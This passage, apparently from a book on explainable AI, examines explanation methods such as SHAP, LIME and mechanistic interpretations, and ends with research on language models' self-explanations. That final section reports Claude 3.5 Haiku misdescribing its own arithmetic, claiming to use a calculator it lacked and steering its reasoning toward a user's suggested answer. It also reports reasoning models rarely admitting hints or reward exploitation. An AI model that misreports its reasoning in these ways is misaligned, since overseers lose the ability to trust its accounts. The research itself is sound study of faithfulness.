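Honegger gives the example of a model that prices a house at 20,000 above the average. The first time someone asks why, the explainer attributes 10,000 each to the size of the house and its pool. The second time, it attributes 15,000 to the location and 5,000 to the garage, so the user can't tell which answer to believe.

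Explainers vary like this because they sample. LIME removes parts of the input at random, and SHAP software usually tries only some of the possible orders for revealing the features. The order can change the scores a lot in the loan model. For the approved applicant with a job and savings, the version of SHAP that fills in blanks from correlated data gives 0.4 to the job and 0.1 to savings if it reveals her job first. If it reveals her savings first, the job gets 0 and savings get 0.5. The Shapley values are the averages, 0.2 for the job and 0.3 for savings.

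Software that drew one order at random would therefore identify the job as the main factor half the time. With ten random orders, it would do so in about 17% of runs, and with 100 orders, in about 0.6%. Sampling is unnecessary with only two features, but 20 features have more than two quintillion possible orders. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* gives the example of a credit model for which SHAP returns different sets of important features when run with two different random seeds.

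Fixing the seed makes the answers identical, but Honegger doesn't count that as meeting the axiom. This seems right, since a different seed would still give the user a different answer. However, Honegger goes too far in claiming that an explainer with a random element cannot be accurate. With 100 orders, the job's score is typically off by about 0.02, and more orders would reduce the error.

Sampling harms explanations more in LORE and EXPLAN, which invent data points around a case and fit a decision tree to them. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* shows five different explanations for a single case, all from the same data, and trees with "phantom branches", rules that cover invented points but no real ones. LUX relies mainly on clusters of real cases, and uses SHAP scores to choose features and to decide where to add the few artificial points it needs. The paper reports that LUX is more consistent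 than LORE, EXPLAN and Anchor, another rule-based method.

Requiring repeated explanations to be identical is reasonable when each is presented as complete, as a full set of scores is, but less reasonable when several explanations are correct. If a lender accepts either a job or savings, an applicant with both could be told on Monday that her job was enough and on Tuesday that her savings were enough. She would learn more than if the lender had repeated the first explanation, though it would have been simpler to tell her both at once.

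### Similar cases and different ones

Honegger's second axiom, separability, requires different cases to get different explanations:

d(a, b) ≠ 0 ⇒ d(e(a), e(b)) > 0

The axiom that distinct cases should have distinct explanations is sensible for two houses priced at 500,000 and 450,000. Size and location may matter for both, but they can't contribute exactly the same amounts to each price. A researcher can check the axiom by explaining a sample of distinct cases and looking for duplicate explanations.

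The requirement that different cases get different explanations fails when the cases differ only in something the model ignores, such as a job entry. Honegger accepts that two fraudulent card transactions should get the same explanation if they differ only in the weather and the model ignores it. The thesis therefore assumes that the model has no more degrees of freedom than it needs, which rules out unused features.

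That assumption excludes some of the cases an auditor cares about most, because the auditor often wants to know whether the model ignores a feature. Even when the assumption holds, the axiom can fail. The lender's model in the earlier example takes savings in pounds as its only input and approves anyone with more than about £1,000. The model uses that input, yet "your savings were well above £1,000" is the right explanation for both someone with £5,000 and someone with £6,000.

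The third axiom, stability, requires similar cases to get similar explanations. Honegger tests it in two ways:

- If the model outputs a number, take one case and rank all the cases by their distance from it, counting both features and outputs. Then rank them by the distance between their explanations. The correlation between the two rankings, ρ, must be above 0, and ideally close to 1. Repeat this for every case.
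- If the model outputs a label, sort the explanations into as many clusters as there are labels. Cases with the same label should have explanations in the same cluster.

Two nearly identical houses priced at 500,000 and 501,000 should get similar explanations. But an applicant with £990 and another with £1,010 are also nearly identical, and the lender rejects one and approves the other. Similar explanations would hide the threshold, which the rejected applicant most needs to know. The cluster test has a different fault. The either-or lender approves one person for her job and another for his savings, and an explainer that correctly separated the two would score lower on the test.

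Honegger recommends treating the axioms as soft criteria, so an explainer might meet one axiom in 100% of cases and another in 95%. This makes sense if exceptions are rare and harmless, but in the loan example they are neither rare nor harmless.

### Perfectly consistent and wrong

The table gives the scores for the job and savings entries on all four possible loan forms, calculated exactly by two versions of SHAP.

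| Form | Blanks filled from correlated data | Correlation broken |
|---|---|---|
| J = 1, S = 1 (approve) | 0.2, 0.3 | 0, 0.5 |
| J = 1, S = 0 (reject) | 0.2, −0.7 | 0, −0.5 |
| J = 0, S = 1 (approve) | −0.2, 0.7 | 0, 0.5 |
| J = 0, S = 0 (reject) | −0.2, −0.3 | 0, −0.5 |

The scores in the middle column meet all three axioms. An exact calculation gives the same result every time, and no two forms share an explanation. For stability, ρ is 0.8 for two of the forms and 1 for the others, and the explanations fall into one cluster of approvals and one of rejections. The scores in the right column fail separability because the two approved forms share an explanation, as do the two rejected forms.

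But only the scores in the right column correctly give the job entry zero. Anyone who reads the middle column as an account of how the model decides will be wrong, and repeating the calculation won't reveal the mistake.

Honegger presents the axioms as necessary but not sufficient for an interpretable explanation. The example supports the claim that they are not sufficient, but it counts against the claim that they are necessary, since the more accurate account of the model breaks an axiom.

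### When methods disagree

When several methods explain the same output differently, researchers call it the disagreement problem. According to *How can we trust opaque systems?*, a 2025 paper by the philosophers Annika Schuster and Florian Boge, some studies have found that SHAP and LIME rarely agree. TCAV and the redrawn celebrity photographs also gave different results, notably about arched eyebrows.

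How much two methods disagree also depends on the measure. For the applicant with a job and savings, one version of SHAP gives 0.2 and 0.3, and the other gives 0 and 0.5:

- Both put savings first, so their rank correlation is 1, which is perfect agreement.
- Their cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of the scores, is 0.83.
- The overlap between the features they name is only one in two, because the first method names the job and savings while the second names savings alone.

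Two methods that rank the features identically would still give an auditor opposite answers about whether the job counted at all. A rank correlation doesn't distinguish a feature that matters least from one that doesn't matter. Any report that two methods agree should therefore say what they agree about.

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) recommends combining explanations that give different but coherent insights and guiding users through them. It argues that letting people explore without guidance is risky because the order in which they see explanations affects how they interpret them. Combining explanations helps when they answer different questions and the user knows which question each one answers, but not when two methods give incompatible answers to the same question.

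### Agreement as a test

Schuster and Boge propose agreement among methods as a criterion of trustworthiness and call it explanatory robustness. They take the idea from the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every method has faults, but if methods with different faults reach the same result, it probably doesn't come from any one method's faults.

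In their notation, z is an input with its output, and X(z) and X̂(z) are the explanations that two methods give of it. The methods agree if

d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε

where ε is a tolerance that depends on the context. The function φ translates one kind of explanation into the other, for example by turning Shapley values into a heat map that a researcher can compare with a saliency map. A second condition guards against methods that agree blindly: their explanations should usually differ when the inputs and outputs are very different.

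Agreement between methods counts as evidence only if each method is also consistent on its own, explaining similar cases or models similarly and different ones differently. Schuster and Boge list several failures to meet this requirement. In one study, adding a constant to the input data led several kinds of saliency map to highlight the wrong things, although the network's predictions stayed the same. Cynthia Rudin has described two radically different predictions with nearly identical saliency maps. Another study examined many methods and found that none fully met the requirement to explain similar cases similarly, though gradient-based methods did better than those that treat the model as a black box.

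The proposal improves on trusting whichever method comes with the software, but methods can share an error. If jobs produce savings, three of the four ways of calculating Shapley values described earlier give the approved applicant's job a positive score. A majority vote on whether the model uses the job entry would therefore overrule the one correct method. Requiring each method to be robust first wouldn't prevent this, since the scores filled in from correlated data satisfied the axioms.

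The errors of real tools are also not fully independent. LIME and the regression version of SHAP differ mainly in their weights, so if a classifier reacts to the grey patches used to cover parts of a photograph, both may attribute that reaction to the photograph itself. LUX uses SHAP scores to build its rules, so agreement between LUX and SHAP adds little evidence that either is right.

Schuster and Boge added the other conditions because they know that agreement can be spurious. They also anticipate the objection that methods with different aims should give different results, so they require all the methods in a comparison to have the same goal, such as explaining a system's overall functioning or explaining an individual decision. These goals aren't specific enough, because the four kinds of Shapley value can all explain the same decision and still answer four different questions.

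A narrower goal, such as finding out what filling in the job entry does to the output, would make the comparison fair. The comparison would also be less necessary, since anyone who can run the model could change the entry and see what happens. Schuster and Boge hold that consistency is generally the only available way to make explanations more trustworthy, because there is usually no correct explanation to compare them with. This may be true of an explanation as a whole, but when two methods disagree, they often predict different results for a particular change, and an experiment can then settle the point without relying on agreement between methods.

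### Explanations as commitments

The explanations so far have described fixed cases, and nobody has had to rely on them later. Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers argue that when someone gives an explanation, listeners expect what that person says and does later to fit it. Dix, Turchi and colleagues, summarising this view in *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI*, describe the expectation as part of an implicit contract that allows people to trust each other and work together. If Alan explains his lunch by saying that he prefers sausages to poultry, his friends will expect him to choose sausages next time. Myers and Chater want AI systems to be consistent with their explanations in the same way.

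Consistency matters because people use explanations to predict what will happen in other cases, and an explanation that doesn't help them do so is of little use. For example, a loan applicant who is told she was rejected because she had no savings will reasonably expect approval once she has some.

Later behaviour can break the contract in several ways. Dix and colleagues illustrate two with cars:

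- *A decision conflicts with an earlier explanation.* Tommaso says that a Fiat 500 is a good car because it is small, and later says he would like a Humvee.
- *Two explanations conflict although the decisions agree.* He likes a blue Fiat 500 because it is small, and then a blue Mini because it is blue.

Neither is necessarily a fault. Tommaso may want a small car only because parking at work is difficult. He may have been comparing the Fiat with an SUV and the Mini with a striped Mini, and the answer should change when the contrast does. A model that has learned from new data may also reach the same decision for a new reason, as a nutritionist might still recommend a varied diet but now cite gut bacteria instead of vitamins.

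Paulino-Passos and Toni (2022), in *On Interactive Explanations as Non-Monotonic Reasoning*, make the idea of a commitment precise. In their example, a system takes two numbers, f and g, and outputs 0 or 1. A user enters f = 5 and g = 0 and gets a 1, with the explanation "if f > 0, the output is 1". She then tries f = 20 and g = 5. She expects another 1 because of the first explanation, but the system outputs 0, with the explanation "if f > 10 and g > 3, the output is 0".

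They call a series of explanations inconsistent if it commits the system to two different outputs for the same input. Taken literally, these two rules are inconsistent. But every input that fits the second rule also fits the first, so the user could treat the second, more specific rule as an exception to the first. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic, meaning that a new premise can overturn an old conclusion. Experiments on conditional arguments suggest that people often reason this way.

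Some revisions are less acceptable than others. Suppose the output for f = 20 and g = 5 had been 1, as the user expected, but the new explanation added that the output is 0 whenever f > 10 and g ≤ 0. She would then have to change her prediction for f = 20 and g = −10, even though her prediction for g = 5 was correct. Paulino-Passos and Toni suspect that this would bother users, but leave open whether it does and which explainers cause such revisions.

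Allowing exceptions also makes a false explanation easy to protect. Suppose the lender tells the applicant with neither a job nor savings that the model rejects people without a job. When the model later approves someone with savings but no job, the lender says that it approves people without a job if they have savings. The second rule is more specific, so the two are consistent. Once the lender adds two more rules for people with a job, its rules predict all four decisions correctly, but it has never withdrawn the first explanation, which named the wrong entry. An honest lender would have replaced all four rules with "the output equals S".

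### Keeping a system to its word

Dix and colleagues offer four strategies for a system whose new decision conflicts with an old explanation. The first two don't change any decisions. The mildest is to point out the conflict, which requires the system to record its past explanations and check new decisions against them. The second is to explain the conflict, for instance by finding a training example that lies between the two cases and shows where the old explanation stops working.

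The third strategy constrains the model when it learns from new data. Developers can add artificial training examples near an old case, labelled to fit the explanation they gave of it. The fourth ensures consistency by letting old explanations take over from the model:

1. When the system explains a case, it saves the explanation as a rule, together with a "patch", the region of similar cases that the rule covers.
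2. When a new case arrives, the system checks whether any patch covers it.
3. If one does, the saved rule makes the decision and supplies the explanation.
4. If none does, the model decides, and the system saves a new rule and patch.

Overlapping patches need some way to decide which rule wins. The system must also define "similar", and Dix and colleagues suggest using the explanation itself:

d(X, Y) = Σ w_f × (X_f − Y_f)²

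where X_f and Y_f are the values of feature f in the two cases, and w_f is a weight based on its importance in the explanation. Cases that differ only in unimportant features then count as close.

This works well if the first explanation was right. Suppose instead that the system's explanation to the applicant with no job and no savings was that she lacked a job. The job entry gets all the weight and savings get none, so everyone without a job is at distance zero from her and falls inside the patch. Because of this mistake, the saved rule rejects all 500 of them, including the 50 with savings whom the model would have approved. From then on, the explanation is consistent with every decision about people without jobs. It is even faithful, because the lack of a job now causes those rejections.

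People can do something similar. Alan may have picked the sausages because they were nearest, said that he preferred them, and ordered them ever since. Warwick Business School's *How can you trust AI?*, an article that presents Chater and Myers's approach for general readers, notes that people often make up plausible reasons for their choices after the fact, without meaning to mislead. Human explanation works anyway, it argues, because listeners test what they hear. It recommends treating AI systems the same way, by asking what would change under a different assumption, cross-examining them and checking their answers over time. It also warns that a system could pass all these checks and still be unreliable, or be trying to deceive its users. (Language models raise this problem in a particular form, because they write their own explanations.)

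Paulino-Passos and Toni cite an argument that an explanation of a single decision can always hide the use of a protected feature, such as ethnicity, but that an auditor can catch the deception by asking about many cases and looking for contradictions. Their own model includes an explainer that keeps a record of every earlier case, and they point out that a dishonest explainer could use this record to avoid being caught. It could give short employment contracts as the reason until that would contradict an earlier answer, then switch to a reason consistent with all of them. But only the explainer uses this record in their model, and the classifier judges each input separately. An auditor could therefore ignore the explanations and compare the decisions on two forms that are identical except for ethnicity.

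## Choosing between rival explanations of one model

When two explanations correctly predict every decision a model makes but disagree about how it makes them, comparing decisions can't show which explanation is right. Researchers encountered this problem in a network that had one hidden layer, on a task that mathematicians understand completely.

### Two accounts of one small network

There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as a single rearrangement. Together, the rearrangements form what mathematicians call a group. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and has to name ab, the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing b and then a. Its inputs are arbitrary labels that don't show where any card goes.

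Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices, which are grids of numbers. A representation, ρ, gives each rearrangement a matrix, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. On this account the network works in three steps:

1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
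3. For each possible answer c, multiply ρ(ab) by ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c, and add up the diagonal of the result. This sum is largest when c = ab, so the right answer gets the highest score.

In the main network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the answers' scores. One records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of two-card swaps. Removing the parts that the explanation relies on destroyed the network's performance, while removing the rest never reduced it and often improved it.

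Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same set-up and found a different algorithm. On their account, the neurons sort rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all those that put the fifth card first. In one of their examples, a neuron helps to determine whether b and then a would put the fifth card first. It adds two numbers:

- −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on which of the five places b sends the fifth card to;
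- 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which of the five places a takes its new first card from.

The total is 0 exactly when the two places match, which means the fifth card ends up first. The neuron passes on only positive totals, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to cover the negative ones. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of a card with a place, are enough to identify the answer.

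Both accounts include neurons that track even and odd, but they differ on most of the rest. In one, the hidden layer holds the product of two matrices, while in the other it holds a list of facts about which cards did not end up where. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks trained from different random starting points use different representations. That could explain why two teams would find different details, but not different algorithms. Stander and colleagues tested their account with causal experiments inspired by those of Geiger and colleagues, and report that it took extensive effort to work out why the two interpretations diverged.

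A third paper, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), argues that both teams missed much of the networks' structure, and offers a new account that combines their accounts. It supports the new account with proofs about the networks' performance, which succeeded for a large fraction of the networks it examined. Many of the remaining networks did not fit the new account, so no single account yet covers every network that has learned the task.

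### Counting the explanations that pass

Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, say that infinitely many explanations can fit a system's decisions but only one matches the process behind them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether the usual tests of mechanisms can pick out a single explanation. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics, where it describes a model whose parameters can be uniquely determined from the data.

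The networks in this study are small enough to search exhaustively. The first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each, and outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An explanation of this network has to state which neurons and connections carry out the computation (the circuit) and what algorithm they follow.

The *where-then-what* strategy looks for the circuit first. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit alone, with the rest of the network deleted, and kept those with an error of zero, where

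error = 1 − (share of inputs on which the circuit and the network agree)

They then looked for a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to describe each neuron in the circuit. A set of gates is a passing interpretation if the value read from each neuron's activation always matches the value its gate computes from the neurons before it. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 passing interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

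In the *what-then-where* strategy, researchers start with an algorithm and use the swap tests described earlier to search for neurons that could hold its intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on this network. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The researchers found 159 ways to place these algorithms in the network with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

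As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the counts, but only up to four gates. This gives some hope that networks trained on more tasks have fewer rival explanations.

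They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

### How many of them are really rivals?

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. Under the stricter test given earlier, two explanations contradict each other only if they predict different results for the same intervention. Some of the pairs that Méloux and colleagues count as incompatible don't meet this test.

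An appendix lists two formulas that pass the swap test in the same pair of neurons. The first formula describes one neuron as "not both" and the other as "at least one", while the second describes them as "both" and "neither". The second formula's descriptions are the first's with 0 and 1 exchanged, so the two formulas predict the same result for every swap.

Another pair of interpretations in the appendix does conflict, but only for neuron values that none of the four inputs produces. Both interpretations agree about two neurons, u and v, that feed the output. On one interpretation the output is "not u", and on the other it is "v and not u". These differ only when u and v are both 0. An experimenter could produce these values by taking the input (1, 1), for which v is 0, and inserting the value of u from the input (0, 1). The first interpretation then predicts an output of 1 and the second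 an output of 0. The circuit-first criteria don't include this experiment, so both interpretations satisfy them.

Two different circuits can also both be real. Each can be enough to produce the right output, just as either of two regions of a photograph can be enough for the label "starfish". Deleting the rest of the network shows that a circuit *can* produce that output, but not that the intact network relies on it.

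The totals therefore overstate the disagreement, but some of the explanations differ in more than their labels. "Not both, and at least one" has different intermediate steps from "only the first, or only the second", and both passed every swap.

Sheh and Monteath's "one true" explanation holds in a limited sense. They accept a printout of every operation as a true account of the process, and there is only one such printout. But there may be several equally accurate ways to simplify it.

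### Would prediction and control be enough?

One response is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the model, rather than require a unique one. In a dispute described by Méloux and colleagues, critics of distributed alignment search warned that its swaps might activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the network works. The method's defenders replied in part that its explanations still made the network predictable and controllable.

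That is a good reply for someone who only wants to steer a network, but it doesn't explain why the network gave a particular output. Overwriting the loan network's second hidden unit reliably turns some rejections into approvals, but only by breaking the cancellation, so it doesn't explain why the model rejected anyone.

Méloux and colleagues compare rival explanations with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, so physicists can use either. Rival explanations of a network are equally harmless if they predict the same result for every intervention that anyone will make, but an engineer who plans to edit one neuron needs an explanation that is right about that neuron.

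Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would help people who want a single explanation, because in their experiments comparing sizes didn't narrow the candidates to one. They suggest stricter causal requirements. An explanation might have to account for all of the network's states and give a causal justification for leaving any part out.

### Ranking explanations by their virtues

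Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from the dispute over the card task and ask what would make one explanation better than another. Explanations must first meet four conditions to count as valid in mechanistic interpretability:

- *Model-level*: they are about the network, not about the larger system that uses it.
- *Ontic*: they refer to things that really exist in the network.
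- *Causal-mechanistic*: they trace a chain of causes step by step, without gaps.
- *Falsifiable*: they make predictions that a test could contradict.

The explanation "The output equals S" is the best answer for a loan applicant, but it may fail the third condition because it skips the hidden units. The printout of every operation meets all four conditions but is a poor explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore rank valid explanations by a longer list of virtues, which they take from several schools in the philosophy of science. They hold that these virtues are reliable signs of truth.

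In the main formulas, E is the explanation, x is the data available when someone devised it, and xᵢ is one item of that data:

- *Accuracy* is P(x | E), the probability of the data if E is true.
- *Fruitfulness* is P(x′ | E), where x′ is data that nobody had when devising E.
- *Co-explanation* is log [ P(x | E) / Π P(xᵢ | E) ], where Π means multiplying over all the items. It measures how much better E predicts the items together than separately.
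- *Unification* is the average value of co-explanation over the data that might turn up.
- *Simplicity* has three versions: the number of entities in E, the length of E in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates E.
- An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small edit would increase log P(x | E) − k(E), where k(E) is a measure of complexity.

The physicist David Deutsch, who proposed the last virtue, illustrates it with explanations of the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter visits Hades. The myth makes a testable prediction, but a storyteller could replace any of the characters without changing the prediction. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains winter and also why Australia has summer at the same time, and changing any detail would spoil the explanation.

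Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues, but they leave researchers to decide how to weigh the virtues against each other. Two teams with different purposes could therefore apply their framework correctly and prefer different explanations.

### Can anyone calculate these scores?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define each virtue mathematically so that there is a consistent way to compute it. But they compare methods with a three-grade rubric, and they never score the two accounts of the card task.

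One difficulty in applying the formulas to the loan model is that an explanation of a network usually predicts definite outputs, not probabilities. If we treat "approve anyone with a steady job" as certain, its accuracy over the 1,000 applicants is zero, because a single wrong prediction makes the data impossible. If we allow it an error rate of 10%, its accuracy is 0.9⁹⁰⁰ × 0.1¹⁰⁰, or about 2⁻⁴⁶⁹. The accuracy of "the output equals S" is 1. Using logarithms to base 2, the steady-job rule could get the higher value of log P(x | E) − k(E) only if it were at least 469 bits shorter than "the output equals S", which is only 152 bits long as ordinary text. The formula therefore picks the right explanation, but only after someone has supplied an error rate.

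Co-explanation is a less reliable guide. "The output equals S" predicts every decision with certainty, so predicting them together adds nothing and it scores 0. On a vaguer explanation, the model always copies the same entry, which is equally likely to be J or S. For each of the 100 applicants whose entries differ, this gives the actual decision a probability of ½. The probability of all 100 decisions together is also ½, because the model copies the same entry every time. Its co-explanation is therefore log₂(½ ÷ (½)¹⁰⁰), or 99 bits. The vaguer explanation scores far higher because it leaves open which entry the model copies. A high co-explanation score therefore can't be a sign of truth by itself, although accuracy still favours the right explanation by only one bit.

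Simplicity is even harder to measure. No program can compute the length of the shortest program in every case, and the other two measures depend on the vocabulary. For example, using only AND, OR and NOT, the algorithm "not both, and at least one" takes four operations, while "only the first, or only the second" takes five. If "not both" and "one but not the other" each count as a single gate, both algorithms take three. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the right measure is an open question.

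Even with an agreed measure of simplicity, the simplest explanation of a network may be false. "The network passes on the savings entry" is simpler than "it adds the job and savings entries, then subtracts the job", and both predict the decision on every form, but the loan network works the second way. Its training rewarded only correct outputs, not a tidy method. Stander and colleagues chose networks that had gone from memorising examples to perfect performance on new ones, partly because such networks have often formed clean circuits. That is a reason to expect simplicity in those networks, but not in all networks. One swap on the second hidden unit would refute the simpler account of the loan network, so whether x includes the results of interventions matters more than how simplicity is measured.

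### Understanding that shortens a proof

Compact proofs offer measures of accuracy and simplicity that a computer can calculate. They are based on the idea that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it performs well without running it on every input.

Suppose a loan form has 30 yes-or-no entries, and the network adds 29 of them in and subtracts them again, leaving only the savings entry. Running every possible form would prove that the output always equals the savings entry, but there are more than a billion forms. Someone who knows about the cancellation can instead check that the weights for each of the 29 entries add up to zero. Those 29 checks prove the same thing, and some of them would fail if the explanation were wrong.

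In general, a checking program V(θ, E) takes the network's parameters, θ, and an explanation, E, and returns a lower bound on the network's performance. There are two ways to judge the result:

- *Tightness*: how close the guaranteed performance is to the actual performance. A loose bound suggests that the explanation misses or misdescribes something.
- *Compactness*: how much computing the proof takes. A shorter proof with an equally tight bound suggests a better understanding.

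Proofs that give tighter bounds are usually longer, and the exhaustive proof, which gives the tightest possible bound, is very long. A good explanation gives a tighter bound for the same amount of computing.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used interpretations of small transformers to prove bounds on their performance. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models, and these had learned to pick the largest of several numbers. Proofs that used more understanding of the model took less computation, and the tightness of the bounds could measure how faithful an interpretation was. The paper calls its evidence preliminary. It could not shorten one part of the proof much, and the proofs did not lead to any qualitatively new insights.

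The main obstacle was an accumulation of small errors with no pattern. Suppose the 30 entries in the loan network cancel imperfectly, so that each can shift the output by up to 0.02 in either direction, and the lender approves any output above 0.5. If the errors are independent, they mostly offset one another, and their total is typically no more than about 0.11. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the errors shift the output in the same direction and total 0.6. That is enough to change any decision, so the proof guarantees nothing even though the explanation is nearly perfect. The paper suggests replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, though these would not strictly be proofs.

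Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly, and Jaburi also works on them, but they say that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models. The method has still been useful on the card task. When *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* failed to obtain a bound, the failure often indicated that the network didn't fit the explanation.

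A compact proof doesn't guarantee that an explanation is the only one. Two algorithms might both lead to short proofs and tight bounds for the same network. The proofs are also about performance on a task, so they may not show what the network does when someone replaces an activation.

### Tests that a false explanation would fail

Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, asks how likely a test is to catch a false explanation. The question comes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who holds that passing a test supports a claim only if the test was highly capable of finding flaws in it. Mayo calls such a test severe. In Watson's notation, a claim passes an (α, β)-severe test if

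1. the measured discrepancy is below a critical value, which a true claim would reach with probability α; and
2. a false claim would have reached that value with probability at least 1 − β.

Suppose an auditor tests the claim that a lender ignores the job entry by changing that entry on randomly chosen forms and checking whether the decision changes. If the claim is true, no decision will change. If the lender instead accepts anyone with either a job or savings, the decision will change for the half of applicants who have no savings, and the chance of seeing no change in ten trials is only 1 in 1,024. Ten unchanged decisions are therefore strong evidence against this rival explanation. They are weak evidence against one in which the job entry matters on just 1% of forms, because the auditor would then see no change in ten trials about 90% of the time. The auditor would need 299 trials for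 a 95% chance of detecting that effect.

Watson finds that most explanation software, including LIME and SHAP, doesn't show how far from the case its scores hold or how uncertain they are. Wachter and colleagues had shown that a linear explanation of a single prediction could give the same feature a positive, negative or zero weight, depending on how wide a range it covered. Repeating the calculation on resampled data would help measure the uncertainty, but would make the software much slower. Watson considers the Anchors method better because it searches for rules that hold with a chosen minimum probability near the case.

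Explanations should also come with larger error rates when features are strongly correlated, because it is harder to tell which one the model used. Watson cites researchers who exploited this kind of weakness by building a racist classifier that passed fairness audits that used both LIME and SHAP.

Watson's argument is about explanations of a model's inputs and outputs, but it applies just as well to explanations of its mechanisms. In the network that Méloux and colleagues studied, two different algorithms both got perfect swap scores, so the swap test was not severe enough to decide between them. In the card task, both teams' accounts passed their own causal tests. If the accounts are incompatible, at least one set of tests failed to rule out a false account. An experiment for which the two accounts predict different results would be stronger evidence than any number of further tests that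 both would pass.

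## Explanations that language models give in their own words

Anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer and get a fluent reply that names specific things, without having to interpret scores, choose a vocabulary of concepts or swap activations. But the reply is another output of the same model, and a false reply can read just as well as a true one. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes that people find such explanations convincing, but that it is unclear whether they describe the model's behaviour accurately.

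### Before the answer or after it

Language models write one token at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far. Suppose a model judging a loan application writes "She has no savings" and then "Reject". The sentence about savings can influence the decision because it comes first. If the model writes "Reject" first and gives the reason afterwards, the reason can't have influenced the decision, though it may still be accurate. Reasoning written before an answer is called a chain of thought. "Self-explanation" usually covers both this reasoning and reasons given after the answer.

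Developers train reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, to write long chains of thought before they answer. A chain doesn't necessarily affect the answer that follows it, because the model may have already selected that answer. Researchers can test whether it does by editing the chain. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased them. How much the answer depended on the chain varied considerably between tasks.

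*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 recent models. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, less than 18% of the sentences were necessary for the answer, and the paper calls such reasoning "decorative". Some models trained to reason with reinforcement learning depended much more on their steps.

Removing one sentence of the reasoning at a time has the same weakness as removing one entry from the form of someone with both a job and savings. If either of two sentences is enough to support the answer, removing just one won't change it, even though the model uses both. The paper also tested whether each sentence was enough on its own, but a sentence can look sufficient when the model would have given the same answer with no reasoning. Deleting the whole chain of reasoning would help to distinguish sentences that duplicate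 each other's support from sentences the model doesn't use.

### How a model explains its own arithmetic

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

The attribution graph described earlier shows parallel paths instead, one for the final digit (5) and others for the approximate size of the sum (about 92). Only 95 ends in 5 among the numbers within five of 92, so together the two results determine the answer. The graph shows no sign of carrying, and the schoolbook method never estimates the whole sum.

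Both accounts predict 95, so the answer doesn't show which is right, but an intervention could. Suppose researchers made the final-digit path produce a 6, as it would for 6 + 0, and left the estimate alone. The schoolbook method would then give 86, because there would be nothing to carry, while the parallel paths would give 96, the number near 92 that ends in 6.

The mismatch probably comes from training. Haiku learned to add because training adjusted its parameters towards correct sums, but it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe carrying. Nothing required the explanation to match the method. A language model trained on thousands of lenders' letters might likewise attribute a rejection to the applicant's employment, regardless of which entry its own decision depended on.

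Chains of thought can go wrong in the same way. On a problem involving the square root of 0.64, Haiku's written reasoning was consistent with the graph, which showed it computing the square root of 64. But on another problem, it needed the cosine of 23,423 and wrote that it was using a calculator. It didn't have one, and the graph suggested that it guessed. When a user had suggested an answer to a similar problem, Haiku chose its intermediate steps to reach that answer. These are single cases, and attribution graphs leave a lot out, so we can't infer from them how often models misreport their reasoning.

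### Adding a hint

To measure how often a model's explanation omits something that influenced its answer, researchers need many cases in which they know of such an influence. They usually introduce the influence themselves. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as suggested answers or a pattern in the position of the right option. These features changed models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

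A 2025 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models by adding six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones. Further reinforcement learning for correct answers raised the acknowledgement rates only modestly before they levelled off. In another experiment, models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

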